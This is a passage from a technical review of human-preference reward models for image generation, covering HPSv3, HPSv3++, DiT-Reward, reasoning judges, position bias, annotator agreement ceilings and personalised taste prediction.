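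A model that gives each image a single score can show that a comparison is uncertain only by moving the two scores closer together, which also changes how those images compare with every other image for that prompt. If the model also predicts a spread around each score, it can show uncertainty while keeping the means apart. But uncertainty about a label depends on the pair, and the model predicts one spread per image, so an image with a wide spread makes even easy comparisons look uncertain. The spread never changes the predicted winner, because the formula always favours the image with the higher mean. It can improve accuracy only by improving the means that the model learns.

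### The larger network matters more than the new loss

Ma and colleagues trained several versions on the same data to see which change helped most.

| Starting network | Loss | Accuracy on HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | Not specified | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | With spread | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Ordinary | 76.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | With spread | 76.9% |

Moving from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter one added 10.6 points, while the new loss added only 0.6. Using a vision-language model was not enough by itself to beat CLIP on every test set. The smaller model beat CLIP by 2.8 points on HPDv3 but did worse on the other three (ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2).

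The CLIP figure may be too low, however. PickScore also starts from CLIP-H, and it scores 65.6% on HPDv3 without training on it. Ma and colleagues used the same training settings for every network, which may have suited the largest one best.

When Ma and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter design only on older datasets, its accuracy on HPDv3 was between 63.4% and 66.6%, about the same as PickScore's. Neither CLIP with the new data nor the large model with the old data did much better than the 2023 models. The improvement came from training the large model on the new data, and part of it probably reflects the similarity between HPDv3's training and test pairs.

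### HPSv3++: one scorer for weak and strong generators

HPSv3 was trained mostly on images from older generators. *HPSv3++* (2026) shows cases in which HPSv3 scores a poor or irrelevant image higher than a much better one from a newer generator. When a developer uses HPSv3 to train a generator, the images for each prompt also become more alike, and so do their scores. In one example, the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which left less signal for further training.

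HPSv3++ collected new preferences using Qwen-Image, a much stronger generator than most of those in HPDv3. Qwen-Image made six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetic quality, which included realistic anatomy and freedom from obvious defects. The best and worst images on each criterion formed a pair, so both images in a pair come from the same generator.

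The team then removed pairs for which both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model disagreed with the annotators. After this and other cleaning, about 212,000 of the original 309,000 pairs remained, 95,000 for text-following and 117,000 for aesthetics. The filter removes some careless labels, but it also removes cases where annotators noticed something both models missed. The test pairs went through the same filter, so they favour scorers that tend to agree with HPSv3.

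Training had two stages. In the first, the team moved HPSv3's design to a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained it on the new pairs. To keep the model from forgetting HPDv3, they compared two gradients at each step, one from the new data and one from the old. A gradient is a list of numbers that determines how training changes each parameter. If the two conflicted, meaning that their inner product was negative, the team removed the conflicting part of the new one:

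g = g_new − (g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) · g_old.

For example, if g_old is (1, 0) and g_new is (−2, 3), their inner product is −2 and the result is (0, 3). The second parameter still changes to fit the new data, but the first no longer changes in a direction that conflicts with the old data.

In the second stage, the team froze most of the network and gave the rest two extra inputs. One is an estimate of the generator's capability, which a small network computes from the images. The other is a number the developer supplies, indicating how far the generator's training has progressed. This stage used the aesthetic pairs and about 54,000 groups of unlabelled images, some from generators of different strengths and others from different points in a generator's training. One part of the loss rewards a larger standard deviation among the scores in a group, and another trains the model to rank images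 from different generators.

| Version | HPDv3 | New aesthetic pairs | New text-following pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3's design on Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the first stage | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the second stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The first stage worked as intended, with large gains on the new pairs and a small loss on HPDv3. The gains from the second stage are harder to explain. Accuracy on text-following rose by 8.3 points, although the only human labels in this stage were for aesthetics. A wider spread of scores probably doesn't explain the gains by itself, since doubling every score doubles the standard deviation without changing how the images rank. When the team trained the first-stage model only to increase the spread, its accuracy on HPDv3 stayed at about 77.5%.

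Learning which generators are stronger could help on HPDv3, where the two images usually come from different generators, but not on the new pairs, which all come from Qwen-Image. The team compared several versions of the capability input but did not test each part of the loss separately, so the source of the improvement is unclear.

With the extra inputs, the same image and prompt can also now get different scores. When the team raised the training-progress number from 0 to 1 for the same images, the average standard deviation for images from the generator SDXL rose from 1.24 to 1.60. Anyone who uses HPSv3++ with a fixed threshold would have to keep the training-progress number constant.

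In a small user study, 12 annotators compared two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, one trained with HPSv3++ and one with HPSv3. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The team chose training settings that made the differences between the reward models easier to see, and acknowledges that these differences were less obvious with gentler settings.

### DiT-Reward: using the generator to judge

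*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from an image generator instead of a vision-language model. A network that can generate a realistic hand must already represent much about how hands look, and that information might also help it score images of hands.

They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion parameters. It learned from noisy, compressed versions of images, called latents, so they add a trace of noise to the latent of each image they score:

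z = 0.995 · z₀ + 0.005 · ε,

where z₀ is the image's latent and ε is random noise. The generator then processes the noisy latent together with the prompt. DiT-Reward takes the vectors for the different parts of the image from four of the generator's 38 layers, averages them within each layer, and joins the four averages. A multilayer perceptron turns the result into a score.

Yang and colleagues trained the network with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the same data mixture as HPSv3. Their model reached 77.6% on HPDv3, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3, and was slightly ahead on the other three test sets. The margins are mostly well under a point, and the two models differ in size and loss as well as in starting network. The result shows that a generator can be about as good a starting point as a vision-language model, but not that it is better.

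They also froze the generator and trained only a small network on top of it.

| Model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, without preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| Frozen generator with a trained score output | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| DiT-Reward, fully trained | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |

The frozen generator does well on HPD v2 and HPDv3, and its 72.3% on HPDv3 is higher than the 66.3% that Ma and colleagues got by training all of Qwen2-VL-2B. But it is barely better than untrained CLIP on ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic, where all the images come from Stable Diffusion and its variants. The frozen features may mostly capture broad differences between generators, and separating similar images seems to require training the whole network.

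Model size mattered here too. A fully trained version based on the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 71.5% on HPDv3, 6.1 points below the large version.

The two starting networks also seem to have different weaknesses. Yang and colleagues trained a generator with each reward model and had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rate the images. Both rated the DiT-Reward version higher for realism and detail, but later in training it followed prompts slightly less well than the HPSv3 version. Yang and colleagues suggest that vision-language models are better at following text, and that DiT-Reward might improve if it also used the generator's vectors for the words of the prompt.

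### Writing out the reasoning first

A model that explains its reasoning before it chooses can give users a way to check its choice. UnifiedReward (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) is a vision-language reward model for both image generation and image understanding, and it can score one output or compare two. Its successor, UnifiedReward-Thinking, was trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of reasoning before its verdict. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that the thinking version was 2.1 points more accurate than the original on HPDv3.

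However, the reasoning may have little to do with the choice. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the two with a second model, which they call the listener. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a random 16% of HPD v2's pairs. For each pair, the model writes ten responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

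The listener is a frozen copy of the model they started from. It receives the images, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the final choice. Its probability for the image people preferred, p, becomes part of the reward:

reward = 1 if the format is correct + 0.5 if the choice is correct + 0.5 · max(0, p − 0.5).

| Final choice | Listener's probability for the preferred image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
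| Correct | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Correct | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The listener can add at most 0.25 to the reward, so a correct choice always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, regardless of how convincing the reasoning is. When the model chooses correctly, it gets a higher reward if its reasoning would lead the listener to the same image.

Gambashidze and colleagues tested whether the reasoning mattered by replacing it with the sentence "I have finished thinking" and having the model choose anyway. They used 5,139 pairs of images from newer generators, where people had largely agreed on which image they preferred.

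| Training | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the listener | 72% | 73% |
| With the listener | 76% | 70% |

The reported margin for each figure is 1.2 points. Without the listener, the model did just as well when its reasoning was missing, so a user who read the reasoning would have learned little about why it chose an image. With the listener, the choice depended on the reasoning. Another language model judged that the reasoning contradicted the final choice in 8.3% of cases, down from 10.1%.

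An explanation can convince the listener and still be false. The listener and the trained model began as the same network, so they probably make many of the same mistakes about images. The gain in accuracy also varies by test set. On ImageReward's test set, the listener raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4%, and the same starting model trained without reasoning scored 66.9%.

### Giving a general model written criteria

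*Auto-Rubric as Reward* uses general models as judges and leaves their parameters unchanged. It turns a small set of human choices into written criteria, which then become part of the judge's instructions:

1. For each labelled pair, a vision-language model writes five explanations of why people preferred the winner, each in the form of criteria that someone could check.
2. In a separate step, a model applies each set of criteria to the same pair to see whether they favour the right image. About 87% pass the first time.
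3. The model rewrites any criteria that fail, up to five times. Fewer than 4% still fail and are left out.
4. A language model combines the rest into a single list.

As few as 100 pairs are enough to build the list. The list Gemini 3.1 Pro produced has ten themes, including lighting, anatomy, material texture and legible text.

Because the criteria are in plain language, a developer can spot problems that would be invisible in a trained network. For example, none of Gemini's ten themes covers whether the image matches the prompt, although the judge receives the prompt. The list also favours natural imperfections such as scratches and frayed edges, which would make little sense for a cartoon. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes the criteria as specific to each prompt, but the judge uses the same combined list for every prompt.

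The criteria raised accuracy on HPDv3 by 3.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 1.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gain for Gemini is uncertain because its accuracy differed between runs by up to 0.9 points, more than half the gain. Its accuracy was 76.6% without criteria and 78.3% with them in the main results, but 75.9% and 79.2% in a separate experiment on the same test set.

### Does the order of the images matter?

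A model that receives two images together may favour one position, whatever the images show. Auto-Rubric measured this position bias by having each judge compare every HPDv3 test pair twice, with the images swapped the second time. An unbiased judge would be equally accurate in both orders.

| Judge | Original order | Swapped | Gap | Gap with criteria | Gap with criteria and human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
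| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 | 31.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 | 28.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 | 27.8 | 8.9 |

The first row means that for at least 34.6% of pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B was right in the original order and wrong after the swap. In those cases it chose the same position both times, so its answer depended on the order. The stronger models were only slightly less biased.

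Gaps this large also imply that the test set's original order usually puts the preferred image in the same position. If the preferred image came first in half the pairs, a bias towards one position would help as often as it hurt, and accuracy would be about the same in both orders. A researcher who tested Gemini only in the original order would report 91.7%, although its average over both orders is 76.6%.

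Written criteria reduced the gap only slightly. Adding examples of human choices with explanations reduced it much more and raised Gemini's average accuracy to 90.8%. That improvement is surprisingly large for a few examples, since HPSv3 reached 76.9% after training on hundreds of thousands of pairs from the same dataset. The examples came from the benchmark's own training data, and the team left these results out of its main comparison with other models, so the results need independent confirmation.

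HPSv3 and DiT-Reward avoid position bias because they score each image separately. A developer using a judge that compares pairs can run it twice, with the images in opposite orders, and average the results, but this doubles the compute.

### How much does each score cost?

Yang and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to score one 512-by-512 image on a single GPU. The last column scales their times up to a million images scored one after another.

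| Scorer | Time per image | Peak memory | Time for a million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-Reward, from the generator's latent | 54 ms | 16.1 GB | 15 hours |
| HPSv3 | 89 ms | 16.0 GB | 25 hours |
| DiT-Reward, from a finished image | 154 ms | 27.2 GB | 43 hours |

DiT-Reward is faster than HPSv3 only when it can use the latent directly, which requires a generator with the same latent format as Stable Diffusion 3.5. For photographs and images from other generators, it has to encode the image first and takes considerably longer than HPSv3.

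At the measured speed, HPSv3 could score 100 images in about nine seconds. A judge that compares every pair of those images would need 4,950 judgments, or 9,900 if it sees each pair in both orders. If it reasons before answering, it also has to generate that reasoning one token at a time for each judgment.

To reduce the number of comparisons, Gambashidze and colleagues pick one image at random as an anchor, give it a score of 0.5, and compare every other image only with that one. For 100 images, this takes 99 comparisons. The scores then depend on the choice of anchor. If the anchor is poor, many of the other images will beat it with a probability close to 1, and the scores of the best image and the merely good ones will differ little.

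## How far do people agree, and what accuracy does that allow?

No reward model can predict every human choice, because two people shown the same prompt and pair of images often choose differently. How often people disagree determines the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, called the agreement ceiling.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement for ImageReward on 778 pairs of images from 40 extra prompts. Two annotators preferred the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The researchers may have agreed more because they had written the annotators' instructions, but with only 40 prompts the difference could also be chance.

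Agreement is higher on HPD v2. Wu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on 78.1% of pairs in its test set, and that a single annotator agreed with the average ranking of the ten annotators on 85.0%.

Liang and colleagues measured agreement on ratings instead of choices. In RichHF-18K, the three ratings of an image were within one point of each other in about 85% of cases, but identical in only about 25%. Part of the 85% is due to chance, because the scale has only five points and most ratings fall near the middle. If people picked ratings at random, with 40% of them a 3, 20% each a 2 or a 4, and 10% each a 1 or a 5, all three would be within one point about 41% of the time. Annotators whose ratings differ by only one point can also have opposite preferences, since one might give image A a 4 and image B a 3 while another does the reverse. These figures therefore can't show how often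 the annotators would choose the same image.

### Agreement depends on which images people compare

Wu and colleagues also report agreement for each pair of image sources in HPD v2. Some of their figures are below.

| Generators compared | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 93.1% |
| GLIDE and DALL·E 2 | 91.5% |
| VQ-Diffusion and LAFITE | 72.8% |
| DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 66.0% |
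| CogView2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 62.1% |

Agreement is high when one generator is much weaker than the other, as GLIDE is, and much lower when the two are similar in quality, whether good or poor.

This seems to explain most of the difference between HPD v2 and ImageReward, whose images all come from Stable Diffusion. The average agreement across the six pairings of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0, DALL·E 2 and CogView2 is 65.1%, almost the same as among ImageReward's annotators. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) calculated Kendall's tau, the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, for the four generators that HPD v2's annotators had ranked highest. The average was 0.302, which also corresponds to agreement on 65.1% of pairs.

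HPD v2's annotators were therefore probably no more consistent than ImageReward's. They were comparing images that differed more.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a share q of people prefer one of two images, where q is at least 0.5. Two randomly chosen people both pick this favoured image with probability q², and both pick the other with probability (1 − q)². Their chance of agreeing is

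a = q² + (1 − q)².

A predictor with no information about who is judging is most accurate if it always chooses the image most people prefer. It is then right with probability q, the share of people who prefer that image. If 80% of people prefer image A, two people agree 68% of the time, but the best predictor is right 80% of the time because it always chooses A, while a second person would choose the other image 20% of the time.

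Solving the equation for q gives (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. This is the ceiling if opinion splits in the same proportions on every pair. At the other extreme, everyone agrees on some pairs and opinion divides evenly on the rest. Agreement and the best possible accuracy are then both 100% on the first kind of pair and both 50% on the second, so the ceiling equals the average agreement. In general,

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

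The lower limit holds because q exceeds the chance of agreement on any pair by (2q − 1)(1 − q), which is never negative. The upper limit holds because the square root is concave, so for a given average agreement, differences between pairs can only reduce the average of q.

For ImageReward, with agreement of 65.3%, the two extremes look like this.

| | Same split on every pair | Disagreement concentrated in some pairs |
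|---|---|---|
| How people choose | 77.7% prefer the favoured image in every pair | Everyone agrees on 30.6% of pairs, and opinion divides evenly on the other 69.4% |
| Agreement between two people | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Ceiling | 77.7% | 65.3% |

ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% could therefore be close to the highest possible accuracy or more than 12 points below it. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since DiT-Reward has reached 67.0% on the same test set. The range is also uncertain, because Xu and colleagues' choice of test annotators may have raised agreement on the test set above 65.3%. If agreement were 71.2%, as it was among the researchers, the highest possible accuracy would be between 71.2% and 82.6%.

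Collecting more judgments of each pair can narrow the range, but a third judgment doesn't help. Two people agree with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q), and three all agree with probability 1 − 3q(1 − q), so the average of either across pairs can be calculated from the average of the other. It takes at least four judgments per pair to learn how unevenly disagreement is distributed across pairs.

All of this assumes that the predictor has no information about the person judging. If people have stable personal tastes, a predictor with information about those tastes could exceed the ceiling.

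### A majority vote is easier to predict

Some test sets combine several people's choices into one label. This raises the highest possible accuracy, because a majority is more likely than one person to pick the image most people prefer. The table shows that maximum for different numbers of voters.

| Share of people who prefer the favoured image | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters | 19 voters |
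|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 81% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With enough voters, the highest achievable accuracy approaches 100% on every pair except those where opinion is evenly divided. Accuracy measured against a combined label is therefore not comparable with accuracy measured against a single person's choice.

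Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many annotators' choices can exceed a single person's accuracy, citing 83.3% for HPS v2 against 78.1% agreement between two annotators. The comparable human figure is probably the 85.0% for one annotator against the averaged ranking, because they seem to have scored HPS v2 against the combined ranking of all ten annotators. Every figure in their breakdown by generator is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, as it would be with one label for each of the 400 test prompts, and the breakdown averages 83.3%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the 85.0% is higher than the score for HPS v2, though it may be slightly inflated if each annotator's own ranking counted towards the average.

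Xu and colleagues also report that individual annotators agreed with the majority 53.9% of the time, which is hard to believe. Under the assumptions above, a person should agree with the majority at least as often as with another individual, which for ImageReward would be at least 65.3%. The researchers, who were not part of the group, agreed with the annotators' majority 73.4% of the time. Counting tied votes as disagreements might explain the low figure, but Xu and colleagues don't say how they calculated it.

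Wu and colleagues nevertheless copied the 53.9% into their comparison of reward models, where it makes almost any reward model look better than a person at predicting the consensus.

### Is PickScore "superhuman"?

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman because it predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, while human annotators managed 68.0%. The annotators were the researchers' friends and colleagues, although the paper calls them experts.

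Kirstain and colleagues qualify the claim by noting that the annotators, unlike the users who wrote the prompts, didn't know what image the user had in mind, or why. "Superhuman" therefore means better than a person without this information. PickScore didn't have it either, but it was trained on more than half a million comparisons made by users of the same app.

The evidence is weak even for this narrower claim. On a test set of 500 comparisons, a gap of 2.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The treatment of ties also favoured PickScore, which used the tie threshold that worked best on the validation set, while the annotators used their own judgment. An annotator who declared too many or too few ties would have scored lower, even with a good sense of what users like.

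Even if the gap is real, its size wouldn't be surprising. If there were no ties and two people agreed 68% of the time, an ideal predictor could be correct up to 80% of the time. Ties change the exact numbers, but a model that has learned the average taste of thousands of users should still predict choices better than one annotator, who is influenced by personal taste. It can do this without detecting anything in the images that people miss.

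### What five votes on each pair reveal

For TASTE, Zhu and colleagues recruited ten professional designers, divided them into two groups of five, and collected five judgments of every pair of designs. The designs, which included posters, logos and presentations, came from four generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts, and the designers compared every pair of designs for a prompt on that prompt's criterion, for a total of 4,320 pairs.

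The designers agreed only slightly more often than chance. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues applied the same method to existing data on films and sushi.

| What people ranked | Average Kendall's tau | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Images from HPD v2's four best generators | 0.302 | 65.1% |
| Designs, by whether the requested text is correct | 0.224 | 61.2% |
| Films | 0.216 | 60.8% |
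| Designs, by overall preference (aesthetics group) | 0.159 | 58.0% |
| Types of sushi | 0.144 | 57.2% |
| Designs, by colour harmony | 0.103 | 55.2% |

Designers agreed more on criteria they could check against the prompt, such as whether the text was correct, than on colour or mood. Training in design evidently doesn't give people the same taste, but all four generators are fairly strong, so the designers had few easy comparisons.

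The votes on each pair divided as follows.

| Split | Observed | If all five designers chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

Zhu and colleagues calculate a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as how accurately one designer predicts the majority of the other four. However, their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people choosing at random would score 68.75% by this formula.

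Leaving out the designer's own vote gives a much lower figure. In a 5–0 split, each designer matches the other four. In a 4–1 split, four of the five do. In a 3–2 split, the two designers in the minority don't match, and each of the three in the majority faces a 2–2 tie, worth half a point. The average is

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small reward model on TASTE that predicted the majority choice with 61.1% accuracy. They concluded that it was about 13 points less accurate than a single designer, but by the corrected figure the two are about equally accurate.

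An ideal predictor could still do better than a single designer, and the splits give a rough estimate of how much better. Let q be the probability that a designer prefers the first image in a pair, and let x = q(1 − q). Five independent voters split 3–2 with probability 10x² and 4–1 with probability 5x − 15x², so the observed shares imply that x² averages 0.0466 and x averages 0.212. The average of x alone implies that two designers agree 57.6% of the time, and that the accuracy ceiling for predicting one designer's choice is between 57.6% and 69.5%. The average of x² limits how much q can vary between pairs, which narrows that range to about 63% to 69%. For predicting the majority of five, the ceiling is between about 70% and 81%. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the designers as random members of a larger population, but the same five people judged every pair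 in their group.

Zhu and colleagues propose a second ceiling, 76.7%, for a model that is always right about 5–0 and 4–1 splits and guesses on the rest. They suggest treating any accuracy above 78% as a likely error. But chance alone produces many 4–1 splits, which even an ideal predictor can't always get right, and a 3–2 split can reflect a slight but real preference. An accuracy of 79% or 80% would be surprisingly good, but it is still possible given the votes.

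Zhu and colleagues also looked for camps of designers with opposing tastes by counting how often the majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random voting would produce such a cycle for 21.1% of prompts, while the rates in TASTE were between 6.2% and 15.0%. They conclude that there were no camps, only a weak shared preference with individual variation. But if five designers form two camps, one camp has at least three members and wins every vote, so the majority's preferences never form a cycle. The low rates are therefore evidence against three or more camps of similar size, but not against two.

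### Do people agree more when they compare or when they rate?

Some apparent disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. To isolate this effect, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same pictures both by rating them and by comparing them in pairs. The pictures were 150 Chinese paintings, not generated images, in three categories of 50. Five experts in each category rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. They also compared 612 pairs on each quality, with ties allowed.

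Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking using Elo, a chess rating method that raises a painting's score when it wins, and raises it more when the opponent is strong. They then measured how similar the experts' rankings were.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W (1 if all experts' rankings are identical) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Rank correlation between two halves of the group | 0.836 | 0.757 |
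| Share of pairs an expert orders in the same way as the group | 0.787 | 0.694 |

With five experts, a Kendall's W of 0.795 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.74 between pairs of experts, and a W of 0.697 corresponds to about 0.62. Comparisons gave a higher W for 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

The comparisons had two built-in advantages over the ratings. Each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, so careless answers had more chance to cancel out. The ratings also used a five-point scale, which leaves many of the 50 paintings tied. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when both methods used the same number of judgments, so the larger number of comparisons can't fully explain the result.

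The 0.787 can't go into the formula for the ceiling, because it describes rankings built from hundreds of comparisons, and each expert also contributed to the group's ranking. But the experiment suggests that people disagree less about which picture is better than their ratings imply. Ratings are still useful for setting the scale. Zhao and colleagues took paintings that the experts rated similarly and used them as reference points for the rest.

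### What happens when researchers drop disputed pairs

Researchers can also raise agreement by removing the pairs people disagree on, as Ma and colleagues did for HPDv3. They report an average "convergence" of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2, and present this as evidence of more reliable annotation.

The meaning of "convergence" is unclear. It can't be the average share of votes for the winning image, because in HPD v2 that share must be at least as high as the 78.1% agreement between two annotators. The two datasets also contain different images, so the increase could come from easier pairs as well as better annotators.

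Removing disputed pairs makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier. In this invented example, half the pairs are clear, with 90% of people preferring the same image, and half are close, with 60% preferring the same image. An ideal scorer always picks the majority's choice. A weak scorer picks it in 90% of the clear pairs but only 55% of the close ones.

| Labels used in the test | Ideal scorer | Weak scorer |
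|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | 75% | 67% |
| Majority of nine people | 87% | 71% |
| Majority of nine, keeping only pairs where at least eight agree | over 99% | 87% |

Each scorer is the same in every row. The last test keeps only about 42% of the pairs, and 91% of those are clear. The weak scorer's failure on close pairs therefore hardly affects its accuracy, even though those pairs matter most for best-of-n selection.

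Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each split of votes, which would reveal this weakness. To do this, researchers would need to keep the disputed pairs in the test set and publish the number of votes for each image.

A filtered test can still reveal failures on easy cases. If HPDv3's test pairs met the 90% agreement threshold that Ma and colleagues mention, an ideal scorer would get nearly all of them right. HPSv3 reaches only 76.9%, so it would be choosing the wrong image in almost a quarter of the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and human disagreement couldn't explain that shortfall.

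## How much of the disagreement is personal taste that a model can learn?

Information about who is judging can help a model exceed the agreement ceiling only if people disagree partly because their tastes consistently differ. A model can learn those tastes from each person's past choices. The rest of the disagreement is noise, where the same person might choose differently if they saw the same two images again a week later. A model can't predict this from past choices.

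One judgment per person can't separate personal taste from randomness in each person's choices. Suppose that in one population, 80% of people always choose image A and the rest always choose image B, while in another, each person chooses A with 80% probability. In both populations, 80% of choices go to A, two people agree 68% of the time, and a shared score that ranks A higher is right 80% of the time.

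| How people choose | How often a person repeats their own choice | Best accuracy if the model knows the person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 80% of the time | 68% | 80% |
| 80% of people pick A 90% of the time, and the rest pick it 40% of the time | 76% | 84% |
| 80% of people always pick A, and the rest always pick B | 100% | 100% |

To tell these populations apart, researchers have to show the same people the same images twice. If people's probabilities of choosing A have variance v, people agree with themselves more often than with each other by exactly 2v. In the middle row, v is 0.04, so the difference is 8 percentage points.

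### What repeated ratings show

*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of personal ratings of artworks, fashion and landscapes, includes 12 images in each category that were shown twice. *Beautiful secrets* (2022), which considers using people's taste in images to log them in, summarises earlier studies. In one, the correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged 0.67 for abstract images and 0.71 for real-world ones. In another, where people saw each image for only half a second, the median correlation was 0.60, but individual correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.90.

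If a rating consists of a stable part plus random error, a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 means that error accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in a person's ratings. If both parts also follow a bell curve, a model that knew the stable part perfectly would correctly predict which of two random images the person rates higher with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π,

where r is the correlation. This gives about 78% to 82%. The stable part includes taste that everyone shares, so a good shared score could get some of the way there.

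The amount of personal taste also depends on who is rating. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) compares two groups who rated the same 2,345 artworks. Individual differences were a quarter to a third as large among 129 university students in Japan and China as among the raters of LAPIS, an earlier dataset. People with close to average taste in artworks tended to have close to average taste in fashion and landscapes too. But people who reversed a common preference in one category were no more likely to do so in another, so a model may have to learn someone's unusual tastes separately for each kind of image.

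### PAMELA: predicting one person's ratings

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduced PAMELA, a dataset of about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 200 people rated an average of 365 images each on a sliding scale from "bad" to "excellent", so each image has about 15 ratings.

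Maerten and colleagues' predictor takes the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, the user's demographic details, and a vector for that user. Frozen networks encode everything except the user vector, which training adjusts to help predict that person's ratings. A small transformer combines all of these to predict a rating. They also trained the predictor on LAPIS and on PARA, a dataset of rated photographs.

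A new user has no vector, so the predictor builds one from those of similar users. It starts with a profile based on 15 images the new user has rated:

p = Σ rᵢvᵢ / Σ rᵢ,

where vᵢ is an image's vector and rᵢ is its rating. It then finds the five training users with the most similar profiles and averages their vectors, giving the closest matches more weight. This may be a poor way to detect taste. Unless the ratings are first centred on zero, even disliked images pull the profile towards them, and two people with identical taste get different profiles if they rated different images.

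On 27 new users, the predictor correctly ordered 66.3% of each person's pairs on average, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. The lead is weak evidence for personalisation, because HPSv3 had not trained on PAMELA's images or ratings. The 66.3% is also the best of 11 reported settings on the test set. The others, which used different numbers of rated images and of similar users, scored between 63.7% and 66.2%. Accuracy fell when the predictor had 20 or 25 rated images instead of 15, although more information about a user should help.

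A fairer test removes the personal information from the same predictor. These accuracies are averages over PAMELA, LAPIS and PARA.

| Version | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Full predictor | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without demographic details | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Without user vectors | 71.2% | 71.9% |

The user vector adds 2.0 points for people in the training data, but the substitute vector lowers accuracy by 1.3 points for new users.

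Maerten and colleagues also tested pairs on which users had opposite preferences. The predictor was right 61.4% of the time for known users and 55.2% for new ones. A single score shared by all users would be right half the time if users were evenly split on each pair, but it could do better by matching the majority on uneven splits. Even the 55.2% may therefore not be entirely due to personalisation.

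Pairs that a user had rated similarly were also difficult, and accuracy rose to almost 80% when Maerten and colleagues excluded them. They attribute the errors on these pairs largely to random variation in the ratings. That is plausible, but pairs with very different ratings are also more likely to contain an image that almost everyone dislikes, which makes them easier for any scorer.

They then used the predictor to rewrite prompts for six known users. In blind comparisons, images optimised for the person judging had an Elo rating of 1065, and images optimised for someone else had 1038. The 27-point difference means people would choose the image optimised for them about 54% of the time, so the predictor had captured only a little individual taste.

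### Fitting weights to past choices

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, represent a user's taste as a set of weights on shared visual qualities. They had a vision-language model label 50,000 images with 512 attributes, such as art styles and colour palettes. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, reduced the attributes to 50 dimensions. They then used both the attributes and people's choices to train a model that scores any image on each dimension.

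The personal part is a Bradley–Terry model:

P(user prefers A to B) = sigmoid(λ · (s_A − s_B)), with λ = G + b.

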